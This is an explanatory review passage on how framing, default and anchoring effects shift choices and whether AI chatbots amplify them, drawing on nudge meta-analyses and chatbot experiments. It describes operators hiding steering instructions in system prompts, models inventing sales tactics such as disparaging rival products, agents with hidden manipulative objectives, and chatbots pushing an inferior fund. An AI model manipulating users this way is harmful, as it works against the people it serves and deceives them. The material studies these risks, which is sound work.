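# Whether simple framing and default effects are enough for AI systems to shift people's choices

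## What framing, defaults and anchors are, and what counts as a simple influence

People's choices depend partly on how the options are presented. Framing effects, default effects and anchoring are three of the most studied examples in psychology and behavioural economics. A framing effect occurs when describing the same options or facts in different words changes what people choose. A default effect is people's tendency to end up with the option that applies if they do nothing. Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that people see first pulls their later judgement towards it.

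Governments and companies use these effects on purpose, often calling them nudges. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) explain in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that a nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or noticeably changing incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge, but taxing or banning unhealthy food is not.

Chatbots and other AI assistants now often present people's options to them. Someone who asks one for a laptop or a pension fund gets a list in a particular order, with particular details and wording. AI models can also argue, flatter and tailor a pitch to the listener, and much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns those abilities. But they may be unnecessary if reordering a list or preselecting an option already changes enough people's choices. That depends on how strong these simple effects are when an AI system delivers them, and on what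 counts as simple.

### Framing

A doctor can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it. Both statements mean the same thing, but patients are far more likely to consent when they hear about survival, according to a 1982 study that Frey and Ethayarajh cite.

In the classic demonstration of framing, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students were given the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people would die, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody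 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. The outcomes are the same in both versions, so the wording alone accounts for the drop.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people choose the sure gain. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people gamble to avoid the sure loss.

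Both programmes save 200 lives on average, but another problem in the same paper suggests that framing can also lead people to choose a worse option. When students faced two choices between money gambles side by side, 73% picked a pair of options that was $10 worse than another available pair, whichever way the gamble fell. In a separate group that saw the pairs already added up, none of the 86 people chose the worse one. Framing can therefore lead people to an inferior option when nobody lays the comparison out plainly, and laying out comparisons is a large part of what people ask chatbots to do.

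### Defaults

An organ-donor form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors, or to tick it if they don't. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues open *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) with this example because a small change in the form goes with a large gap in sign-ups between countries. Online shops also set a default when they put an item in the basket in advance.

The best-known case of a default effect comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), which studied a large American company that changed the rules of its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled every new hire automatically, putting 3% of their pay in a money market fund, and anyone could opt out or change the settings. By June 1999, 86% of the employees hired under the new rule were taking part, compared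 with 49% of those hired in the year before it.

Madrian and Shea compared successive cohorts of hires, not people randomly assigned to the old or new rule, so the comparison is rougher than it looks. The earlier cohort had also been at the firm about a year longer, and participation rises with time in the job, so the gap is if anything too small. At the same length of service, only 37% of the earlier cohort had joined. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period when it changed the rule, but that seems to have mattered little, since two earlier cohorts with different waiting periods joined at almost the same rate.

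The default also influenced how much people saved. About three-quarters of the automatically enrolled participants contributed exactly the default 3%, a rate chosen by only around one in ten participants from other cohorts. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new cohort would have joined without automatic enrollment and chosen a different rate, but contributed 3% only because it was the default.

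### Anchoring

If a seller asks $12,000 for a used car, the buyer's counter-offer will probably be higher than if the seller had asked $9,000.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used a number that could not possibly be informative. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. (The wheel was rigged to stop only at those two numbers, a detail from LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's later book.)

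People can create their own anchors. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in rising order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

Unlike the number on the wheel, a figure from an AI assistant may be right, so a user who moves towards it could be taking good advice. Studies of advice therefore often report weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight on advice of one half. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice was.

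### Why people stay with a default

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms for defaults, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

Defaults work partly through effort, since keeping the preselected option takes no work and changing it takes some. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement, which made the default much harder to leave. Retirement plans offer a partial test of how much effort matters. Some employers still ask workers to opt in but fill in the contribution rate and the investments for them. NBER's *The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings* reports that this easier sign-up raises participation above ordinary sign-up, but not to the level reached with automatic enrolment.

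People may also read the default as a recommendation. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, people took the default as a sign of what the policymaker thought they should do (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006, *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*). Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them.

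The last mechanism is a sense of already owning the default option. Giving it up then feels like a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains. This is close to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is presented as the current state of affairs. *Default pull* also lists inattention, which may explain some of the effect because people who don't notice a pre-ticked box leave it ticked.

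Jachimowicz and colleagues examined which of the three matters most by having two trained raters score 58 sets of results from earlier studies. Defaults worked better where the design suggested a recommendation or a status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn against reading much into that because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

When a trusted assistant sets the default, its influence should depend on why people stick with defaults. If they do so to avoid effort, trust doesn't matter, and the default's strength depends on how easy the interface makes it to switch. A default should then be weak in a chat, where the user can just type "the other one", and strong in a long application that the assistant has already completed. If people take the default as advice, the same ticked box should influence them more coming from a trusted assistant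 than from a bank's website, and much less once they learn that the bank is paying for it. If people keep the default because they feel it is already theirs, its influence should depend on the strength of that feeling, which phrases like "your new account" would encourage and which probably grows with time.

If people read frames and defaults as advice, these effects may not simply be mistakes. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, argue that speakers and policymakers tend to choose frames and defaults that carry relevant information, so responding to them is at least partly rational. That seems right when an assistant works for its user, but an assistant that works for someone else could benefit from users responding the same way.

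### Three grades of influence

Suppose a bank's chatbot helps customers choose between three savings accounts. The bank wants them to pick Account B, which earns it the most but pays customers slightly less interest than Account A. It could encourage this in three ways.

A chatbot helping a customer choose a bank account could make a presentation change, an influence limited to order, preselection or wording, with no attempt to argue for an option. It could change the order by listing Account B first, or make Account B the default by ticking it in the application form. It could frame the account's terms as "three free withdrawals a year" rather than a fee from the fourth withdrawal on. It could also set an anchor by asking whether the deposit will be more or less than $5,000 before asking how much the customer wants to deposit.

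The bank could instead give the model a plain instruction that names the option to favour but doesn't explain how to persuade anyone. For example, the bank might add a single line to the system prompt telling the model to steer customers towards Account B where it can. The system prompt is the text an operator gives a model before the conversation starts, and users usually can't see it.

Or the bank could supply tactics on top of the goal. It might give the model personal data such as the customer's spending history, train it on conversations that ended in a sale, or list persuasion techniques such as stressing that an offer ends soon.

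An influence that is simple for the operator to set up may not be simple in the form the customer sees. A ticked box looks much the same to the bank and to the customer, but a model has to turn a one-line instruction into sentences, and its training text included a lot of sales talk. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), models told to steer shoppers towards sponsored e-books came up with their own tactics, including casting doubt on rival titles and tailoring the pitch to the reader. So if a plain instruction shifts choices, that is evidence that the operator needs little skill, but not that a simple message was enough.

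Some cases fall between the grades. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a mock grocery shop. These agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, on a user's behalf. One version of the shop preselected a product, and another labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Both are nudges in the usual sense, but only the preselection is a pure presentation change, since the label gives a reason to buy.

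### Four questions, and how to measure the answers

Whether simple influences are enough involves four questions: whether a simple influence shifts a single choice at all, how large the shift is, whether it lasts or builds up with repeated use, and whether tactics add anything to it. Each needs its own answer, because a real effect may be too small to matter, and a large one may be gone by the following week.

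To show that an influence had an effect, a study needs a control group of people who face the same choice without it. Halimeh and colleagues offered two products per category and varied which one was the target, so their control group should choose the target 50% of the time. A rate well above that among nudged people is the effect of the nudge. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, guards against researchers running many comparisons and reporting only the one that came out well. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered rerun of the 2006 default experiments with 602 Americans.

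The two main units of effect size are percentage points and standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If the share of customers choosing Account B rises from 20% to 27%, the effect is 7 percentage points. The same rise is 35% in relative terms, which sounds larger. An effect in standard deviations is the difference between groups divided by the spread of the outcome, which makes it possible to compare results measured on different scales. If deposits typically vary by about $500 around their average and an anchor raises the average by $100, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

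To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers have to measure it a second time. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that they can still measure after a stated time. Defaults retain their effect more easily than frames because a default stays in force until someone changes it. Employees in Madrian and Shea's study were still contributing 3% up to fifteen months after the company hired them. A frame continues to influence someone after a conversation only if it has changed their mind or is used again in the next one.

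Testing whether manipulation tactics add to an AI's influence requires two groups in which the AI has the same goal but only one version has the tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that had a hidden objective with another that also had a list of established manipulation strategies. They describe the first agent as simple, but it already had the user's personality traits, a points system that rewarded harmful choices, and a prompt to reason about the user's vulnerabilities. The experiment can therefore show what a list of strategies adds to an agent with those features, but not what tactics add to a plain instruction, because neither agent was given only a plain instruction.

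## How large these effects are among people without AI

Predictions about nudges delivered by AI should start from how well nudges work without it, but researchers disagree about that. Different teams have analyzed the same collection of more than 200 studies, with one estimate of the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations and another close to zero.

### The average nudge, before and after correction

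*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies covering about 2.1 million people. Mertens and colleagues first reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations and later corrected it to 0.43. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 39% and 61% of people saying yes.

The study sorted the nudges into three kinds. Information nudges change how people learn about the options, for example through rewording, labels or comparisons with neighbours. Structure nudges change how the options are arranged, and include defaults. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intended. Many of the nudges do more than change how options are presented. For example, a letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' gives the household a reason to cut back.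 Structure nudges had the largest average effect in every area the study examined.

Publication bias can inflate such averages. Researchers are more likely to write up a trial that worked, and journals are more likely to publish it. Suppose twenty teams each test a useless nudge on 100 people. By luck, a few will see a rise of 15 percentage points and a few a fall of 15. If only the teams with a rise publish, the nudge will appear to have a large effect. In a trial of 10,000 people, chance moves the result by only a point or two, so when small trials report the biggest effects, it may be a sign of publication bias. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their data, but they judged the bias moderate and kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

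*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines two corrections. The first estimates how likely each type of result was to be published. If trials without a significant result are published a tenth as often as trials with one, each published trial without a significant result counts as about ten. The second compares the trials' effect sizes with their precision to estimate what a perfectly precise trial would find. The method runs many versions of both corrections and gives the most weight to those that best predict the published results.

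The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. A second analysis, which kept only the most precise result from each study, gave 0.11.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected average | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

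The paper's title is easy to misread, because the evidence against an average effect was strong only for information nudges, the group that includes rewording. For all nudges together, the first analysis favoured neither an average effect nor the lack of one, and the second weakly favoured an effect. For structure nudges, the evidence was inconclusive, and the corrected average could be as high as 0.4 or 0.5.

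Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got similar overall averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults.

### Why a near-zero average can include strong nudges

Nudges vary widely in their effects, so an average near zero doesn't mean that they all do nothing. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the research methods blog Replication Index, reran Maier and colleagues' model and found that the true effects of different nudges have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.04, about one nudge in five has a true effect above 0.3, and about one in eight has an effect at least that large in the wrong direction.

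The dispute is over negative results that may exist but were never published. About 91% of the estimates in the collection are positive. The corrections for publication bias assume that effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so placing its centre near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Replication Index argues that the data fit equally well with most nudges having a small positive effect, a few having a large one, and very few backfiring. The average effect would then be above zero.

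Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of negative effects. In several areas the published effects stop abruptly at about zero, which they think is a sign that researchers suppressed unfavourable results. They also found that 63% of the published effects were smaller than the average of 0.43, because a few very large effects pull it up.

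One of those very large effects came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. The meta-analysis recorded it as 3.08 standard deviations. The figure was so large because many customers finished their main course and got the same score, which left little variation to divide the effect by. According to Replication Index, the effect was about 0.80 standard deviations when measured by the calories in the whole meal, which is still strong.

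The blog's preferred estimate for nudges that work in the intended direction is 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair estimate of how strong successful nudges are, but it is too high as a forecast for an untested nudge, because it leaves out all the negative results and nobody knows beforehand which nudges will fail. Data Colada, another blog on research methods, objected to the whole exercise, arguing that 0.43 averages results that can't sensibly be compared. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to preselect an option, who needs an estimate for defaults alone rather than an average that includes cafeteria portions.

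### Academic trials and government trials

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids this dispute by using trials from two nudge units, teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. One unit worked with American federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. Both recorded every trial they ran, so nobody could hide the failures, and most of the results had never appeared in a paper. The final set has 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people.

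On average, a nudge in these trials raised the share of people doing what the government wanted, such as getting a vaccine, by 1.4 percentage points. In a comparison set of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this 7.3-point gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The journal average therefore seems to overstate the effect of a typical nudge by about 5 points.

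*RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos's earlier version of the study, reports that a typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A trial with 484 people can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, and most of the effects that the nudge units found were smaller than that. The academic nudges also involved more face-to-face contact and more changes to the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly rewrote and simplified letters and emails.

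The two lines of evidence use different units but give similar results. The government nudges raised take-up from about 17.2% to 18.6%, or roughly 0.04 standard deviations, which is also the average Maier and colleagues found after correcting for unpublished failures. The exact match is partly luck, because the mix of nudges differs. The agreement is still informative, because the two sets of studies barely overlap and the government set needed no such correction.

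Defaults are largely missing from this comparison. The researchers excluded the only government trial that changed one, and institutional constraints mostly prevented the nudge units from changing defaults. The 1.4-point figure is therefore a good guide to the effects of better wording, reminders and social comparisons in official messages, but not to the effect of preselecting an option. A company that runs a chatbot faces fewer such constraints because it can change the defaults in its own product at any time.

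Experts overestimated the effects in the government trials. In a forecasting survey, the median guess for the average effect was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the real figure. People who ran nudges professionally came closer, guessing 1.95 points.

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 have generally moved the averages down further, or at least not restored them:

- Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses, which also covered incentives and training. The average effect of 0.173 standard deviations fell to 0.063 after correction, and it was clearly above zero.
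- *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a similar exercise limited to nudges, with 14 meta-analyses and 1,638 studies. Its average was 0.27. One correction for publication bias left that intact at 0.29, and another, which discounts the larger effects of small studies, cut it to 0.004.
- *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) pooled 89 studies of messages about other people's health habits and found a small effect that disappeared after correction.
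- Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change after adjusting for publication bias*.

The estimates of 0.29 and 0.004 in the second of these reviews differ only because of the choice of correction, and the review warns that such corrections can go too far. No single corrected average deserves much confidence. The reviews do support a typical effect well below 0.43, with large differences between nudges.

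Besides publication bias, *Scaling Nudges* (2025) points to motivation and substitution as reasons a nudge's effect can shrink when a government or company applies it widely. A reminder helps people who already wanted to act, and a trial may have recruited a larger share of them than the general population contains. A nudge can also look successful on a narrow measure when people have only swapped one behaviour for another.

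### Defaults

The default meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues covers 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 people in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 when the researchers allowed for results that came from the same article. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average.

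Other pooled estimates are similar. Mertens and colleagues estimate the effect of defaults at 0.62, and *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates it at 0.58. The 0.58 estimate uses only 14 results, and the true effect could be anywhere between 0.17 and 1.00.

Default effects vary widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, clearly fewer people chose the option when it was the default. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results, and the rest reflects real differences between the defaults, the people or the studies.

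Some of those differences are predictable. Defaults in consumer choices were about 0.7 standard deviations stronger than defaults elsewhere, after the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. Defaults in environmental choices were about 0.5 weaker. The researchers speculate that people may hold firmer preferences about the environment than about products. They also rated how strongly each default came across as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a one-point higher rating on either added about 0.3 to the effect. Together, these predictors left most of the variation unexplained, so a company could not use them to forecast how well a particular default would work.

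Defaults may also have less effect when people take time to think. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that the default had little or no advantage among people who took longer to decide. These people may differ in other ways, such as caring more about the choice. But if deliberation itself weakens defaults, a chatbot that talks someone through the options would influence them less than a checkout page with a ticked box.

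Publication bias seems to be a smaller problem for defaults than for nudges in general. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method that fills in studies that seem to be missing when the published results are lopsided. It added eight studies with large effects, which raised the average effect to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to the full nudge collection, it cut the average from 0.43 to 0.08. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect the default studies were missing because researchers don't bother to publish another confirmation that defaults work.

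Caution is warranted because tests of this kind are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do, as the researchers acknowledge, and because their search for studies ended in May 2017. After the harsher correction by Maier and colleagues, the average effect of structure nudges was only 0.12 to 0.23. But structure nudges include both defaults and other rearrangements, such as changing the range of options, so the result doesn't show how large the effect of defaults alone would be.

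### Framing and anchoring

Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis of framing in risky choices that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points when people are split almost evenly between two options. Tversky and Kahneman's outbreak problem, the most famous example of framing, produced a difference of 50 points, more than three times the average.

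The best check on framing and anchoring is to have many laboratories run the same experiments and report every result, as the Many Labs project did in 2014 with 36 groups of participants. The outbreak problem again produced a framing effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large but only a little over half the size of the original. Anchoring had larger effects. On each of four questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, the average answers of people who saw a low number and people who saw a high one differed by more than one standard deviation.

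Standard deviations don't show how close people's answers came to the anchor. For that, researchers use the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, using medians instead of means, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The gap between people's estimates was therefore a bit more than a third of the gap between the meaningless numbers they saw.

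The same calculation can be used for an AI assistant. Suppose it mentions a $900 laptop to some users and a $1,500 laptop to others before asking about their budget, and the average budgets are $1,000 and $1,180. The index is the $180 difference in budgets divided by the $600 difference in prices, or 0.3. But the index depends on which anchors the researcher picks. If the assistant had mentioned a $2,700 laptop instead of the $1,500 one and those users' average budget had still been $1,180, the index would have been 0.1, even though the effect on budgets was the same.

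Anchoring very reliably shifts people's estimates when they have only a vague idea of the answer, such as the height of Everest. How much it affects their later choices is less clear. Someone with a higher budget in mind may still buy the cheaper laptop, and someone who knows what laptops cost is presumably less affected by an anchor.

### How much shrinkage to expect

Of the three effects, defaults have the strongest evidence for predicting what people will choose. They have the largest average effect in studies of choices, and that effect doesn't depend on hypothetical scenarios. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference between laboratory and field experiments, and at the company that Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment raised participation by at least 37 percentage points with real pay at stake. Anchoring is at least as reliable in the laboratory, but it mainly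 affects estimates. Framing has a real but clearly weaker effect, and the corrected results for information nudges suggest that many everyday changes of wording do little.

Outside the laboratory, wording and similar light changes can reasonably be expected to shift choices by one to two percentage points, about a sixth of the published academic average. Most of that gap arises because the published average is exaggerated. There is no comparable adjustment for defaults, which could plausibly shift choices by tens of percentage points where people have weak preferences and decide quickly, and by almost nothing where they don't.

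Small experiments with AI can exaggerate effects in the same way. A trial needs nearly 12,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 17.2% to 18.6%. An experiment with a few hundred users could easily miss an effect of that size, and if the result were statistically significant, chance would have made the effect look several times larger than it was.

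## Experiments that put framing, defaults and anchors into conversations with AI

A chatbot could weaken framing and default effects, because people can ask it questions before they choose. It could also strengthen them, because a long conversation is tiring and people may treat the chatbot as an adviser. In some experiments the chatbot only presents a classic scenario, while in others it also suggests an answer, which people may follow whether or not it is right.

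### Classic tasks delivered by a chatbot

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) put six well-known choice problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot running on GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model.

Three of the problems tested framing. One was a version of the outbreak problem, and another gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. The third asked people to choose between driving and public transport for a 10-mile trip, with or without a mention of the environment. Mentioning the environment gives people a reason to choose public transport, so it changes more than the presentation.

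The other three problems tested status quo bias. In the college problem, people chose between a job at a prestigious college on the east coast and one at a less prestigious college on the west coast, where a permanent post was more likely. Some people had just received both offers, while others already worked at one of the colleges. The remaining two problems were about dividing a road-safety budget and choosing between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment.

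Before presenting the problem, the chatbot held either a simple or a complex conversation on an unrelated topic. In the simple one, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex one, it gave performers' fees and number of shows only relative to those of other performers. People had to compare the performers and then remember the details of the fourth performer. They rated this conversation about one standard deviation more mentally demanding than the simple one.

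The table converts Pilli and Nallur's effect sizes into percentage points, assuming people's choices split about evenly. If the split was lopsided, the true differences are smaller.

| Problem | Effect tested | After a simple conversation | After a complex conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | Framing | 10 (not significant) | 36 |
| Miles or minutes | Framing | 14 (not significant) | 7 (not significant) |
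| Mention of the environment | Framing | 11 (not significant) | 28 |
| Road-safety budget | Status quo | 38 | 39 |
| College jobs | Status quo | 23 | 28 |
| Investment | Status quo | 4 (not significant) | 2 (not significant) |

Status quo bias was strong in two of the three problems. Effort can't explain this, because staying and switching each took one typed reply. Some of this preference may be sensible, since a person who already works on the east coast has reasons to stay there. The chatbot never preselected an option, so the experiment provides little evidence about how preselected options affect choices in a chat.

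The study doesn't show whether a chatbot makes people more or less biased than a paper form does, because no group answered the same problems on a form. Compared with the original studies, the effect was the same size for the budget problem and less than half as large for the college problem.

Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation strengthens framing effects but not status quo bias. The evidence on framing is weaker than it looks. The framing experiments had 548 participants, and the reported significance levels imply that each person answered one problem. That would put about 46 people in each group, so the margins of error should be about twice as wide as the paper reports. On a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference between simple and complex conversations as large as the one observed about one time in 13 for the outbreak problem and about one time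 in four for the transport problem.

The idea is still plausible, since earlier psychology experiments found stronger framing effects in people whose minds were busy. If it holds for chatbots, it would matter for shopping, because comparing five laptops on price, memory and battery life is similar to the complex conversation. An operator could then get a stronger effect from the same frame if the customer had already worked through many specifications.

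A companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), reports robust biases in a chatbot experiment on status quo bias with 1,100 people. The experiment has the same three scenarios and number of participants as the status quo half of the larger paper, so it is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

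### An AI model that was meant to help

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested whether AI advice protects people from biases. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US worked through hypothetical scenarios. A control group had no AI. A second group could ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth also had to consult it, but BIT had instructed the model to ask thought-provoking questions instead of giving answers.

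The bias was in the scenario, and nobody had told the model to favour an option. Among people who had to consult the ordinary version, three of the four biases shrank:

- **Sunk costs**, or money already spent that no choice can recover. People had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Without AI, the share sticking with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among people who had paid $300 up front than among those who had paid $30. With AI, the gap was 16 points.
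- **Outcome bias**, or judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. A taxi driver took the route with the lower risk of delay, and the passenger either caught or missed a flight. Without AI, a missed flight raised the share switching to the worse route by 32 points, compared with 10 points with AI.
- **Anchoring.** People said whether more or fewer than a certain number of babies are born in the US each day, and then estimated the figure. The number was 100 or 50,000, and the question stated that it was random. The higher one raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with it. On the anchoring index, that is a drop from 0.48 to 0.04.

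On the births question, people who consulted the AI apparently dropped the random number and took the model's, which was about right. In BIT's regression results, their median answer was roughly 8,800 births a day after the low anchor and 9,700 after the high one, compared with a true figure of about 9,900. The version of the AI that only asked questions did not clearly reduce any of these three biases, so the benefit seems to have come from giving people answers rather than making them think harder.

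The AI's advice made the fourth bias, the decoy effect, worse. A decoy is an option that makes another look better by being clearly inferior to it. BIT offered participants an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. Without AI, the decoy did not increase the share choosing the print-and-online subscription, contrary to earlier studies. The share choosing the cheaper subscription fell by about 10 points, so some people must have picked the decoy.

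Among people who had to consult the AI, the share choosing the cheap subscription fell from roughly 85% to 55%. BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. Without a decoy, the model could mistake the expensive subscription for a pricing trick, which pushed people towards the cheap one. With one, the model could correctly warn that the decoy steered people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the logical choice.

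BIT also included a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Without AI, people were about 71 points more willing to approve of diverting a train than of pushing a man off a bridge. The gap was 14 points smaller among people with the questioning version, perhaps because the questions drew attention to what the two cases have in common.

The AI's help didn't carry over. When BIT took the AI away and gave people new sunk-cost and decoy problems, those who had used it were no less biased than the control group.

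Many people dropped out of the experiment, which is a serious weakness. In the control group, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary version and 65% of those who had to consult the questioning version. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions about how the dropouts differed from those who finished, several results could shrink a lot or even reverse. The reduction in anchoring is easier to believe than the other results because its cause is obvious.

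### The AI's answer as an anchor

In the births question, the AI's number took over the job of the random one. The formula for weight on advice, the share of the gap that a person closes after seeing the advice, is:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a repair will cost $200, an assistant suggests $300, and the person settles on $260. The weight on advice is (260 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

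The number alone doesn't measure whether the advice helped. If the repair turns out to cost $250, the advice cut the person's error from $50 to $10, but if it costs $200, the first guess was exactly right and the advice made it wrong. An average weight of 0.6 is also ambiguous, since it might mean that everyone moved 60% of the way to the AI's estimate, or that six people in ten copied the AI and the others ignored it.

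There is a standard benchmark for how much weight advice deserves. If the person and the AI make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combined estimate gives the AI this weight:

best weight = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If a person's estimates are typically off by $40 and the assistant's by $20, the person should give the assistant's estimate a weight of 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.8. The person in the repair example, who gave it 0.6, would then be trusting the AI too little. If the assistant were less accurate than the person, a weight of 0.6 would be too high.

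### When the answer is wrong

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro reported in July 2026. They tested what happens when an AI gives people deliberately wrong suggestions on hard questions. The 3,132 participants could always reply that they didn't know.

People who saw a suggestion were much less likely to admit they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made only a small difference.

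The loss of accuracy shows how much damage a wrong answer can do, but it doesn't measure how gullible people are. Someone who gets 60% of questions right alone and always follows an AI that gets 90% right would score 30 points higher in ordinary use, but zero in an experiment that includes only the AI's mistakes. The drop in "I don't know" replies and the rise in confidence are more worrying, because they suggest that people became less aware of how little they knew.

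In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested both good and bad advice. Participants in their online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but had significantly less effect.

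The chatbot was actively promoting a fund, so the 30 points don't measure the effect of a bare answer or a change in presentation. But they do show that a conversation can lead people to an option that a direct comparison would rule out.

### Seeing the answer before or after making up one's mind

If an AI's answer works as an anchor, its effect should depend on when people see it. People who have already formed a view can compare the answer with it, but those who see the answer first may only adjust it, as the students who multiplied eight numbers apparently adjusted the result of their first few steps.

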